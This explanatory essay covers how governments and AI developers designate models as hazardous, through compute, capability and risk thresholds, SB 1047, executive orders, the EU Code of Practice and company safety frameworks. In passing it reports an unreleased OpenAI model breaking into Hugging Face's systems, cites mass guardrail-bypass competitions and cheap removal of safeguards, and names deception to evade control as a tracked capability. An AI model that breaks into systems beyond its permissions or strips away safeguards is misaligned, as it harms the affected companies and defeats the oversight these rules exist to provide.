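# Designating AI models as hazardous by named capability or developer-run tests

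## What it means to designate an AI model as hazardous

Designating an AI model as hazardous means deciding that it belongs to a class of models subject to stricter rules or requests. Regulators in other fields routinely make this kind of decision. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote at the governor's request, gives the example of American banks. A bank with $250 billion or more in assets counts as "systemically important", and the Federal Reserve monitors it more closely than other banks.

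For AI, the practice is only a few years old. In 2023 the Biden administration's Executive Order 14110 set a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, the number of arithmetical operations used to train a model. The White House rescinded that order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold of 10²⁵. Companies have also set their own thresholds. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour et al., 2025) describes how 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to say at what point a severe risk from a model would become intolerable. A developer usually does this in a safety framework, a published policy on which abilities it will watch for and what it will do when a model has them. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026).

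Nearly all of these rules concern "frontier" models, a term with several definitions. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, use the definition from the Seoul summit, which covers general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". A general-purpose model can do varied tasks, such as writing code, summarising contracts and answering chemistry questions. Models lose frontier status as more capable ones appear, so GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2024 but no longer is. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives a definition that is easier to check, which includes any model or system no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of general benchmarks. Other definitions include danger as a criterion or use only the amount of compute. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) finds no single agreed definition and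 notes that some people call the term hype.

Being advanced and being dangerous are different properties. A small model built only for virology could be dangerous but very poor at everything else, and it would not be a frontier model under most of these definitions.

### How a dangerous-capability test works

A government worried about bread might want to know whether a model can teach a complete beginner to bake a sourdough loaf.

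The testers first define the ability: someone who has never baked gets from flour and water to a risen loaf within two weeks. Then they choose tasks to measure it. The cheapest is a written quiz on fermentation, which a computer can mark in minutes. Having a professional baker grade the model's instructions is better but more expensive. The most expensive option is to recruit 100 beginners, give half of them the model and the internet and the other half only the internet, and count how many in each group bake a risen loaf.

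Before running these tests, the testers try to get the model's best performance out of it, a step called elicitation. Without enough effort at this step, a capable model will get a low score. The testers use a version that doesn't refuse questions about yeast, give it whatever tools a real user might have, and allow it several attempts.

Suppose 30 of the 50 beginners with the model produce a risen loaf, compared with 20 of the 50 without it. The success rates are 60% and 40%, so the uplift, meaning the improvement over what people could already do, is 20 percentage points. If the government had set its threshold at 15 points beforehand, the model would exceed it, and whatever rule goes with the threshold would apply.

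Even in this simple example, with only 50 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval on the uplift runs from about 1 point to about 39, so the true figure could easily be above or below the threshold. The uplift also depends on the baseline. It is 20 points when compared with using the internet, but might be 3 when compared with using last year's model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) criticizes developers for measuring the added risk of a new model against differing baselines.

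Real tests look for dangerous capabilities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists cyberattack skills, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge, manipulation, deception, AI research and the ability to act without supervision. The thresholds are usually stated in words rather than numbers. The developer Anthropic describes two in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It reaches the higher level, CB-2, if it could replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. Anthropic judged that its model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and said it was somewhat uncertain of this.

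US law caps lead in toys, another of the California report's examples, at 100 parts per million, which a laboratory can measure. "Meaningfully help" can't be measured that way, so somebody has to judge whether a set of test results amounts to it. How well those results track real danger is also disputed.

### Hazard and risk

Safety engineers distinguish between hazard and risk, which are nearly synonymous in ordinary speech. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) gives the standard definitions, in which a hazard is a potential source of harm and risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) applies these terms to language models in a table that lists the hazard in one column and rates its severity and likelihood in the next.

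An AI model's hazard is what the model could do if nothing restrained it. The risk also depends on who has access, how many of those people want to do harm and are competent enough to try, what the safeguards block, and how well the rest of society can defend itself. Koessler and colleagues point out that a dangerous ability may never lead to harm, for instance because malicious actors cannot access the model.

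Anthropic's September release is a clear example. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Anyone can use Fable, which has extra safeguards against requests in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards, and only vetted people and organisations get direct access to it. An earlier pair, from June, worked the same way: according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the public version redirected certain cyber, biology and chemistry requests to a weaker model. Within each pair, the hazard in the weights is the same, but the route by which it could lead to harm differs.

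Keeping a hazardous model's weights on an offline computer in a locked room, where only four trusted researchers can use them, makes the risk low but leaves the model just as hazardous. If a thief copies the weights, the risk rises suddenly even though the model has not changed.

A low-risk verdict is only as reliable as the safeguards behind it, and safeguards can fail. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* cites a competition that produced more than 60,000 successful attacks on the guardrails of 19 commercial AI systems. Anthropic, however, reports no evidence of a critical-severity way around Fable 5.1's safeguards. Because safeguards can fail, many people want to designate models by hazard, which stays with the weights, and use risk to set how heavy the duties should be. The objection is that a hazard-only rule treats a model in a locked room the same as one on the open internet.

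### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

Most designation rules set a threshold for some quantity and treat any model that exceeds it more strictly. Most of the debate concerns three quantities.

- A compute threshold is a limit on the number of operations that a developer uses to train a model.
- A capability threshold is a level of some dangerous ability, such as the bread-baking line above.
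- A risk threshold is the most harm, in likelihood and severity together, that a regulator or company will accept.

Koessler and colleagues treat compute as a proxy for capability, because models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, and capability as a proxy for risk. Both proxies are imperfect, but they are far easier to measure than risk. For example, a developer knows its compute budget before training starts.

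Risk thresholds are the most principled kind of threshold, and other industries use them. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Aviation can use such a number because it has long records and its failures are well understood. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, acknowledges that AI has no comparable history and reports that capability thresholds have become the most common kind in safety frameworks.

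Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds indirectly, to set capability thresholds. A company would decide how much harm is too much, identify the ways an ability could cause it, and set the capability threshold at the level of ability where the estimated risk crosses that limit. The researchers also noticed that companies mostly considered whether an ability could cause a disaster and not how likely it was to do so, which can make thresholds too strict.

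Two years later, the gap remains. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that capability thresholds often neglect outside factors such as who the attackers are. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but doesn't explicitly tie its capability thresholds to that definition.

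### The four choices in a designation rule

Whoever writes a rule has to settle four things: the criterion, who measures it, who decides, and what follows.

Regulators can also use criteria other than the thresholds above. The California report sorts the options into properties of the developer (such as number of staff), the resources spent on the model (money or compute), the model itself (its test results), and its impact (how many people use it). It recommends matching the criterion to the purpose, so a rule against misuse of dangerous abilities would use tests for those abilities. But test results exist only once there is a model to test, and user numbers only after release, so a regulator who wants to influence how a company trains a model cannot wait for either.

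The developer, an outside firm or a government laboratory can test a model. At present, developers do most of the testing. Anthropic, for example, ran most of its tests on Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in-house and brought in external testers for some of the rest.

The organization that measures a model's capabilities need not be the one that decides whether the model is hazardous. An agency could decide using a company's measurements, or the reverse. The California report is wary of letting a company alone determine whether a rule covers it, and cites an earlier New York AI policy to warn that very few companies may then find that the rule applies to them. By contrast, US Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 gives the director of the National Security Agency the decision on whether a model is a "covered frontier model" (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal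 Register, 2026).

The consequences of designating a model as hazardous range from minimal to extensive. Under the 2023 order, developers had to notify the government and share the results of adversarial testing. The EU requires the provider to evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against theft. Other schemes only ask for cooperation. The choice of consequences affects all the other choices, because a scheme can tolerate many more mistaken designations if they lead to a phone call than if they delay a release.

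### Missing a hazardous model, and burdening a harmless one

Any rule for designating models as hazardous will make mistakes, either missing a hazardous model (a false negative) or catching a harmless one (a false positive). The Frontier Model Forum's brief shows how a compute threshold does both, because small models with dangerous abilities fall below it while large benign ones exceed it and add to evaluators' workload. The false positives also make false negatives more likely, since evaluators who spend time on large harmless models have less time to find small dangerous ones.

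The two kinds of error affect different people. When a rule misses a hazardous model, the harm falls mainly on the public, who had no part in the decision to release it. The developer pays for the tests and bears the delay if a rule catches a harmless model, and some of the burden passes to users. Anthropic says that Fable 5.1's filters will block some benign requests, because it chose a wider safety margin to account for the model's stronger cyber abilities. A security engineer may therefore have an innocent request blocked. The developer sees the expense of a needless test immediately, but nobody notices a missed model until something goes wrong.

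A little arithmetic shows what the argument turns on. Let *p* be the probability that a model is hazardous, *M* the cost of missing it if it is, and *B* the cost of burdening it if it isn't. Assume, generously, that designation prevents the harm entirely. Then designating is worthwhile when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*B*, or

*p* > *B* / (*B* + *M*).

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a needless burden, a 1% chance of hazard is enough to justify designation. If the two are equally bad, the chance has to be above 50%. People who agree about a model's test scores can still disagree about designating it because they assign different values to *M* and *B*.

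Raman and colleagues favor caution and want thresholds with margins of safety. The California report puts more emphasis on the risk of rules so burdensome that they curb innovation. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma" because acting early can lock in measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. Several developers faced this choice in 2025, when their tests could not rule out that their models would give novices meaningful help in making biological weapons. They released the models with additional safeguards, accepting a possible false positive to avoid a possible false negative.

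### The four positions

The debate over how to designate models has four main positions.

- Name the dangerous capabilities in law, so that everyone knows which abilities bring a model under the stricter rules.
- Rely on developers' own tests, since developers know their models best and already run most of the evaluations.
- Let government measure and decide, so that a company has no say in its own designation.
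- Use training compute or company size, which are crude but much easier to establish than a dangerous ability.

Methods of designating a model as hazardous differ in how much they depend on whether the tests measure danger and whether developers report what they find. Relying on developers' tests works only if both are true. Government measurement can work even when companies shade their reports, but if the tests are poor, it will produce poor answers at public expense. A rule based on compute or model size mostly avoids both problems, but its criterion may have little to do with harm. Naming capabilities in law settles what counts as dangerous but not who determines whether a given model qualifies, so how vulnerable this method is to the two problems depends on who does the testing.

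Real regimes mix these positions. Under the EU's AI Act, compute is the default criterion, but the regulator may also consider capability tests and the number of business users. A scientific panel can also alert the regulator to a model below the compute threshold. Once a model is classified this way, its provider must carry out the evaluations.

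## The case for naming dangerous capabilities in law

If a legislature worries that a model could help a novice make a nerve agent, the most direct approach is to name that capability in the law. Training compute, staff numbers and revenue are all proxies for whether a model has it.

Such a list should also last longer than a compute threshold. Engineers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same compute, so a fixed threshold becomes a less accurate measure of danger over time. A criterion such as "helps a novice make a nerve agent" describes the same danger however the model was trained. The list can also exempt large models that are harmless.

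Raman and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which researchers made simple changes to a small model built to find new medicines. In less than six hours it generated 40,000 toxic molecules, including new ones that the researchers predicted would be more toxic than known chemical warfare agents. Somebody would still have to synthesise and deliver these molecules to use them as weapons. But the model was a narrow chemistry tool, so a rule that covers only giant general-purpose models would miss it.

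The case is also political, because companies that write their own thresholds decide how much danger everyone else must accept. Raman and colleagues cite a survey in which 51% to 78% of AI experts agreed that third parties should set the thresholds for intolerable risk. Legislatures make that choice in public, and a statute gives developers notice before they build the model.

### What SB 1047 counted as hazardous

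California's SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, shows what happens when legislators try to write this down. The April 8 version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a "hazardous capability" as the ability to enable any of four harms:

- a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that causes mass casualties
- at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, in one incident or several related ones
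- at least $500 million of damage from a model that acts on its own in ways that would break the criminal law if a human did the same
- other threats to public safety and security of comparable severity.

The ability counted only if the harm would be "significantly more difficult" to cause without a covered model, the bill's term for a model large enough to fall under it. This clause excluded help that people could easily get elsewhere, such as a recipe from a library book.

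The dollar figures measure the size of the disaster but not how much the model contributed to it. No laboratory can test a model by causing $500 million of damage to the power grid, so someone would have to estimate the possible loss from a test score. The drafters set no number for "mass casualties".

The definition also covered abilities that appear only after outside experts modify the model to demonstrate them. The experts could train it further, connect it to tools or remove its safeguards. Including these abilities makes the definition a rule about hazard rather than risk. However, the April text didn't limit how much the experts could retrain the model, and with enough retraining they would be building a new one. The version that the California Legislature published on June 5 partly fixed this weakness by no longer classing a model as a derivative of the original if its fine-tuning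 used more than 25% of the original training compute.

### How a developer could clear its own model

In the April text, a developer could avoid most of the bill's duties by making a "positive safety determination". To make one, it had to be able to reasonably exclude the possibility that its model had a hazardous capability or came close to having one, after allowing for a safety margin and later modifications.

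A developer could clear a model before training, when there was nothing to test, by comparing it with one that someone had already cleared. The planned model would have to score lower on all the relevant benchmarks and be no more capable in general. Only companies at the frontier would have needed to make their case without such a comparison.

Those companies had to secure the model, build in a way to shut it down, and write a protocol naming the test results that would clear it. After training, they ran the tests. If the results were good enough, they certified the model and most of the duties no longer applied. Otherwise, they had to put safeguards in place before release, and they could not release the model while an unreasonable risk of one of the listed harms remained.

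The developer therefore judged its own model, though with some checks. If it cleared a model before training, it had to certify the clearance under penalty of perjury. It could correct a good-faith error by reporting it and ceasing to operate the model. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the March version, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), points out that an unreasonable determination gave no protection.

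By June the determination had become a "limited duty exemption". Developers now had to give only "reasonable assurance" that the model had no hazardous capability, where before they had to exclude the possibility. The drafters defined reasonable assurance as less than full or practical certainty. The change was sensible because testing can't prove that a model lacks an ability.

For its June 18 hearing, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) then set out amendments that eliminated the exemption. The amendments kept the listed harms, slightly reworded, under the name "critical harm". Developers would still have to assess whether a model could cause one.

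Removing the exemption turned SB 1047 into a rule based on computing power, though the bill still listed harms. The exemption was the only provision under which a model's abilities affected whether the full duties applied. Without it, those duties fell on every model that had used more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing power, however harmless the model turned out to be.

Supporters of removing the exemption could say that this closed an obvious loophole, since companies would have been granting the exemption to themselves. But it also meant that a developer with a large, harmless and well-tested model could no longer qualify for one.

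The legislature passed the bill in August despite opposition from much of Silicon Valley, including OpenAI (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*). Governor Newsom vetoed it on September 29. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he argued that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could create a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be "equally or even more dangerous". He also objected that the bill applied stringent standards to even the most basic functions if a large system performed them.

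Both of Newsom's complaints support naming capabilities. The missing exemption would have addressed part of his complaint about basic functions, and a capability rule with no compute threshold would have addressed his complaint about small models. But he also wanted the law to consider whether a system operates in a high-risk setting or uses sensitive data. Those criteria concern how a system is used, so they could miss a dangerous model inside an ordinary chatbot.

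In a statement published by the California Senate, one of the bill's sponsors, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, called the veto a "dangerous gamble" because catastrophic threats might emerge quickly. That is a fair argument for acting early, but it doesn't address small models. California's next attempt, SB 53, relied more on developers' own published frameworks.

### The federal and European lists

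Two other lists can be compared with California's. The White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), better known as Executive Order 14110, defined a "dual-use foundation model" partly by three dangerous abilities. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act, lists four risks that providers must always assess, as CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, explains.

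| | SB 1047 (June 5, 2024) | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | EU Code of Practice (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | A chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon causing mass casualties | Substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to make, acquire or use such weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks |
| Cyber | $500 million of damage from attacks on critical infrastructure | Powerful attacks through automated discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities | Cyber offence |
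| Autonomy | $500 million of damage from a model's own conduct, if criminal in a human | Evading human control through deception or obfuscation | Loss of control |
| Manipulation | Not named | Not named | Harmful manipulation |
| Anything else | Other grave threats of comparable severity | Open-ended: the abilities are examples | Other risks that the provider identifies |
| Models in scope | Over 10²⁶ operations costing over $100 million | Broadly trained, with at least tens of billions of parameters | General-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |

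The lists mostly agree on the dangers, but California's drafters named the disaster that could result, while the White House named the ability that might lead to it, which is much closer to something a tester can measure. A model that deceives its overseers would meet the order's wording as soon as someone observed the deception, whereas SB 1047 would cover it only if the deception could lead to $500 million of damage.

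Like SB 1047, the order counted a model as meeting its definition even if the developer had added technical safeguards to block the dangerous uses. Paul Scharre (2023) of CNAS, a Washington think tank, explains why: training a foundation model can cost tens of millions of dollars, but someone can often train away its safeguards for a few hundred.

The last row of the table is a problem for supporters of this approach. Perhaps the best argument for naming capabilities is that a law can then cover a small but dangerous model, yet none of the three texts would have covered the drug-discovery model that produced 40,000 toxic molecules. That model was far too narrow for the order or the Code, and SB 1047 covered only enormous training runs.

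The lists also did little to designate models in practice. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, notes that the order's reporting rules applied above a compute threshold, and that companies never had to run specific evaluations or report particular capabilities. The European rules also start with compute, and the Code's list only determines what the provider examines afterwards. In a statement that opens the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the Code's safety rules, the experts who led the drafting ask the European Commission to explore thresholds that take capability into account.

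Drafters have a practical reason for adding a size limit. A list of capabilities defines which models are dangerous, but developers can't use it to decide which models to test. Without a simple first filter, every student who trains a model would need to check whether it can build a bioweapon. A legislature could reduce the problem with a different filter for specialised models, such as one covering any model trained mainly on toxicology or pathogen data, which might at least catch the drug-discovery model.

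### A model that raises success from 2% to 3%

Critics also say that words like "significantly" and "substantially" don't set a measurable threshold.

Suppose that 2 in 100 novices who try to make a certain biological weapon succeed with the internet alone, and 3 in 100 succeed with a new model. The developer can truthfully report that the model raises the success rate by one percentage point, while a critic can truthfully report that it makes success 50% more likely.

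SB 1047's definition depends on whether the attack would be "significantly more difficult" without the model. On average, attackers would need 50 attempts per success without it and about 33 with it. The definition doesn't settle whether that difference is significant. A prosecutor could argue that it is, and the company's lawyer could reply that 97 novices in 100 still fail with the model.

Executive Order 14110 leads to the same argument over a different adverb. Its definition also requires "high levels of performance" at dangerous tasks, but this doesn't settle the matter either. A 3% success rate sounds low, but it could result from novices carrying out excellent instructions badly.

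Under the EU Code, the provider must assess the case, because weapons are always on the list. But each provider writes, and must justify, its own risk tiers and criteria for what is acceptable, so the provider judges whether one point is too much.

Raman and colleagues propose treating a model as an intolerable risk if it raises an attacker's chance of success by at least 25 percentage points at any relevant stage of an attack. They chose this figure as a "substantial" increase, well above what is detectable, that still leaves a safety margin before a "severe" one. The invented model is far below this threshold.

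So a number does decide the case, but this threshold gives strange results when the baseline is low. From a baseline of 2%, a model would have to raise success to 27% to qualify. A model that raised it to 20%, ten times the baseline, would not. The researchers also propose a threshold for tests that compare novices with experts. Under it, a model is intolerable if it takes novices at least halfway to expert performance and the gain is at least 10 points. If experts succeed 30% of the time, the threshold is 16%, so a rise from 2% to 20% would qualify but a rise from 2% to 3% still would not.

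Expected harm also depends on how many people attempt the attack, which neither the ratio nor the percentage-point increase measures. Raising the success rate by one percentage point adds a tenth of a successful attack if ten people try over a decade, and ten successful attacks if a thousand try. A legislature could base its rule on the expected number of successful attacks, but that would be a risk threshold, and it would require estimating the number of attackers, which nobody can do with much confidence.

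A very fine threshold would be unenforceable. A trial would need about 3,800 novices in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 3% success rate from a 2% one at the usual level of statistical significance.

The best reply to the critics is that laws often use words like "reasonable" and "substantial", which regulators and courts define over time. SB 1047 would have created a state division to issue guidance. This approach works well enough for clear cases, since a model that raised novices' success rate from 2% to 40% would satisfy any of these definitions. But it works badly in borderline cases, because a developer has to decide before any court has ruled, and SB 1047 would have required developers to certify some of their answers under penalty of perjury. A legislature that wants predictable results should put a number in the guidance, accept that it is somewhat arbitrary,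 and revise it.

### Compared with what?

As with the bread test, the uplift depends on the baseline, which rises as other AI models improve. SB 1047's April text compared a model with a world that had no covered models. The June text added exempt covered models to that world, so the baseline included the help available from all of them.

The effect could build up over successive models. Suppose the first model raises novices' success rate from 2% to 3%, and the developer judges this insignificant and claims the exemption. The next model is compared with 3% and raises the rate to 4%. After ten such models the rate is 12%, six times the original, though no model added more than one percentage point. Each relative increase is also smaller than the last, falling from 50% for the first model to 9% for the tenth.

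Raman and colleagues call this a slippery slope, and worry most about open-weight models, which anyone can download. A company can't recall weights that thousands of people have copied, though it can withdraw a model it hosts. If each open release is judged only against the previous one, the total danger can grow a great deal without any release appearing to cause it.

The argument for a moving baseline is that restricting a new model achieves little if attackers can get the same help from an old one. Policymakers call the danger a new model adds "marginal risk". In 2024 NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, found too little evidence of marginal risk to justify restricting open weights. It recommended that the government keep the option of restricting them and gather better evidence.

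A law could keep the baseline from shifting by fixing the date of comparison. Raman and colleagues note that Anthropic's 2024 policy did something like this by referring to the information on the web around 2023. But almost every ordinary model will eventually beat the 2023 internet, and the rule will then designate all of them. Testing will also get harder, because participants in 2030 can't easily use the internet as it was in 2023.

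Still, a fixed-date baseline seems better for deciding whether a model is hazardous. If ten available models can each help a novice build a weapon, an eleventh with the same ability is just as hazardous. The current baseline is more useful for setting duties, since heavy restrictions on the eleventh model may accomplish little.

### Dangers that nobody listed

A list of dangerous capabilities reflects what its drafters feared when they wrote it. Harmful manipulation is in the 2025 Code but not in the 2023 order or the 2024 bill. Raman and colleagues go further and include discrimination, toxic content and economic disruption, arguing that a narrow focus on advanced capabilities can distract from hazards that already exist. The designation in Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 is narrower and concerns only advanced cyber capabilities, so it would not cover a model that could help design a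 pathogen but was bad at hacking.

All three lists in the table have a catch-all for this reason, and the Code's is the broadest. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), a commentary by a Dutch AI policy organisation, providers must look for risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society's well-being. Harm to democratic processes is one example it lists.

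A catch-all for "other grave threats" fills the gap, but it weakens the main advantage of a list, which is that everyone knows in advance which capabilities matter. Regular revision is a better answer. The experts who led the Code's drafting recommended a review about every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. An agency can make such updates more easily than a legislature can, so a workable statute would probably name the main dangers and let a regulator add to them.

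### Skills that defenders need too

The remaining objection is that some named capabilities are dual-use. The order named "automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation", but corporate security teams also look for weaknesses in their own systems and often write a working attack to prove that a weakness is real. A model that is excellent at this will match the description no matter who uses it. The same is true in chemistry, as the drug-discovery model showed.

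Better drafting won't separate harmful uses from protective ones, because both require the same skill. SB 1047's focus on outcomes doesn't separate them either, because a model that can find flaws in a power grid's software could be used to cause $500 million of damage or to prevent it.

The law can still treat each capability differently. Raman and colleagues suggest setting a firm threshold earlier for chemical, biological and nuclear capabilities than for cyber capabilities, because new physical defences are often slower and more expensive to build than software patches. They also think AI is more promising for cyber defence than for biological defence, though they acknowledge predictions that more complex models will favour attackers.

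The importance of the overlap between offensive and defensive uses depends mostly on what designation leads to. A ban on models with a named cyber capability would take a useful tool away from defenders. The 2026 order is much less restrictive. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes voluntary national security oversight, with no formal licensing or required approval before release. Under a scheme like that, a security company can keep using a designated model to find flaws in its clients' systems.

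## The case for relying on developers' own tests

When a law names a hazardous capability, such as helping a novice make a nerve agent, someone has to find out whether a particular model has it. The developer is the obvious candidate because it has the model before anyone else, employs the people who trained it, and has enough computing power to run it thousands of times.

Developers have access to a model first, which matters because a model can do harm before its release. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that someone could steal a model that only employees use, or an employee could misuse it, and that the technical teams working with the model will be the first to know of such risks. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. A regulator that tested only finished products would not yet have examined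 the model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the breach as one reason to strengthen monitoring and containment at every stage of training.

Developers can also test a model while they are still training it. Hastings-Woodhouse compares how often older safety frameworks required such tests, based on growth in "effective compute" (training compute adjusted for better algorithms). OpenAI required tests at every doubling, Anthropic at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind at every sixfold increase. A 64-fold increase would therefore require six rounds of tests at OpenAI, three at Anthropic and two at Google DeepMind.

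The developer can also test the model's capabilities more fully. An outsider who tests the public version of a chatbot is partly measuring how well it refuses. OpenAI's main safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), calls for testers to use a version that almost never refuses, at its highest settings and with the best available tools. If OpenAI plans to publish the weights, the testers should also retrain the model as an attacker might. And because a developer knows what it trained the model on, it can check whether the model has already seen the answers to a test.

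Developers can also update their own tests as models improve. In August 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. Three months later GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76%, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). SB 1047 took more than twice that long to go from introduction to the governor's veto. If a statute had named that exercise as its test, the test could have become too easy before legislators amended the law. A company can replace a test in an afternoon and, if the result is alarming, restrict the model the same day.

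### From a threat model to a designation

OpenAI's framework shows how a company turns a test into a designation. The version described here dates from April 2025. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

The company starts with a threat model, an account of how an AI ability could lead to severe harm. It tracks an ability closely only if it can describe a plausible route to the harm and can measure the ability. The harm must also be severe, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Finally, it must be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021. The three areas that qualify are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Nuclear weapons don't qualify, partly because researchers can't fully study their development outside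 a classified setting.

OpenAI sets two thresholds for each area. A model is High if it significantly increases an existing danger, and Critical if it creates a new kind of danger. In cybersecurity, a High model can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automatically find and exploit useful vulnerabilities. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

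OpenAI then runs a set of automated tests on every covered model. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI sets in advance as a sign that the model may have reached the level. If the threshold on the hacking exercise were 60% (an invented figure), GPT-5's 27% would fall short, while the later model's 76% would prompt a closer look, which could involve experts trying to misuse the model, laboratory studies, or tests by an outside organisation.

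Staff report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for more tests. It makes a "holistic judgment" that also considers how good the tests were, so a score alone doesn't determine the decision.

A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. A separate report lists the ways the harm could happen, the safeguards against each, and how well they work. The group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the decision.

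OpenAI has added more reviews since the Hugging Face breach. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) describes three stages (research, use by employees and release to the public), with a safety review before a model can move to the next one. OpenAI also concluded that it should train frontier models without live internet access.

As the Frontier Model Forum argues, setting thresholds in advance makes these decisions less improvised. But the Forum also says that how to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold is still an open question. OpenAI relies on a committee's judgment, which is sensible when the tests are rough but makes the outcome hard for outsiders to predict.

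### How precise are the thresholds?

Most thresholds are defined in words rather than numbers, and the companies define the lower ones similarly. To reach OpenAI's High level in biology, a model must give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance", compared with the tools available in 2021, that enables them to create a known threat. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold also depends on meaningful help to someone with basic technical training. Neither definition makes clear whether the model in the earlier example, which raises novices' success rate from 2% to 3%, meets the threshold.

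The upper levels differ more. OpenAI's Critical level covers a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that can make a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention. Anthropic's CB-2 covers a model that could replace the rare experts. On a plain reading, a model that gave a leading virologist the last missing step towards a new pathogen but couldn't replace her would be Critical at OpenAI and below CB-2 at Anthropic. A regulator would therefore be wrong to treat the two labels as equivalent.

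OpenAI comes closest to a numerical threshold in its self-improvement category. It rates a model Critical in that category if the model is a superhuman research scientist, or if it speeds up progress so much that, for several months, a generation of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. The company's example is the step from o1 to o3, which would have to take about four weeks. An outsider with access to the company's records could check the speed-up, but only after it had lasted for months.

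*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* compared Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 and found DeepMind's thresholds the vaguest. DeepMind tied its "Critical Capability Levels" to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the phrase, and it mostly had one level per danger, while OpenAI and Anthropic had several. The researchers gave DeepMind 25% for clearly worded thresholds and the other two companies 50% each. DeepMind did better on security because it matched its levels to published standards for protecting a model's weights and gave reasons for each match. Anthropic has since replaced the policy that the researchers graded.

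OpenAI's own documents give reason to doubt that its thresholds follow closely from the amount of harm. Its main framework covers only disasters with thousands of victims or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In May 2026 the company published OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. It covers much smaller disasters, including a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Yet the top two of its three biological tiers use nearly the same words as High and Critical in the main framework. OpenAI could reply that the same ability leads to both small and large disasters. Still, if the company had derived its thresholds from the harm it was willing to accept, a dollar limit less than a hundredth as large would probably have led to a lower threshold.

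OpenAI is right to compare every biological threat with the tools available in 2021, because a moving baseline would let the accepted level of risk rise gradually. The company may relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model with weaker protection, but it has to announce the change and stay more protective than that rival.

### The designations so far

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a computer, and rated it High for biological risk. That December the company said it was planning as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity, and in February 2026 it applied that level to GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5, from September 2026, and Fable 5.1 had both reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

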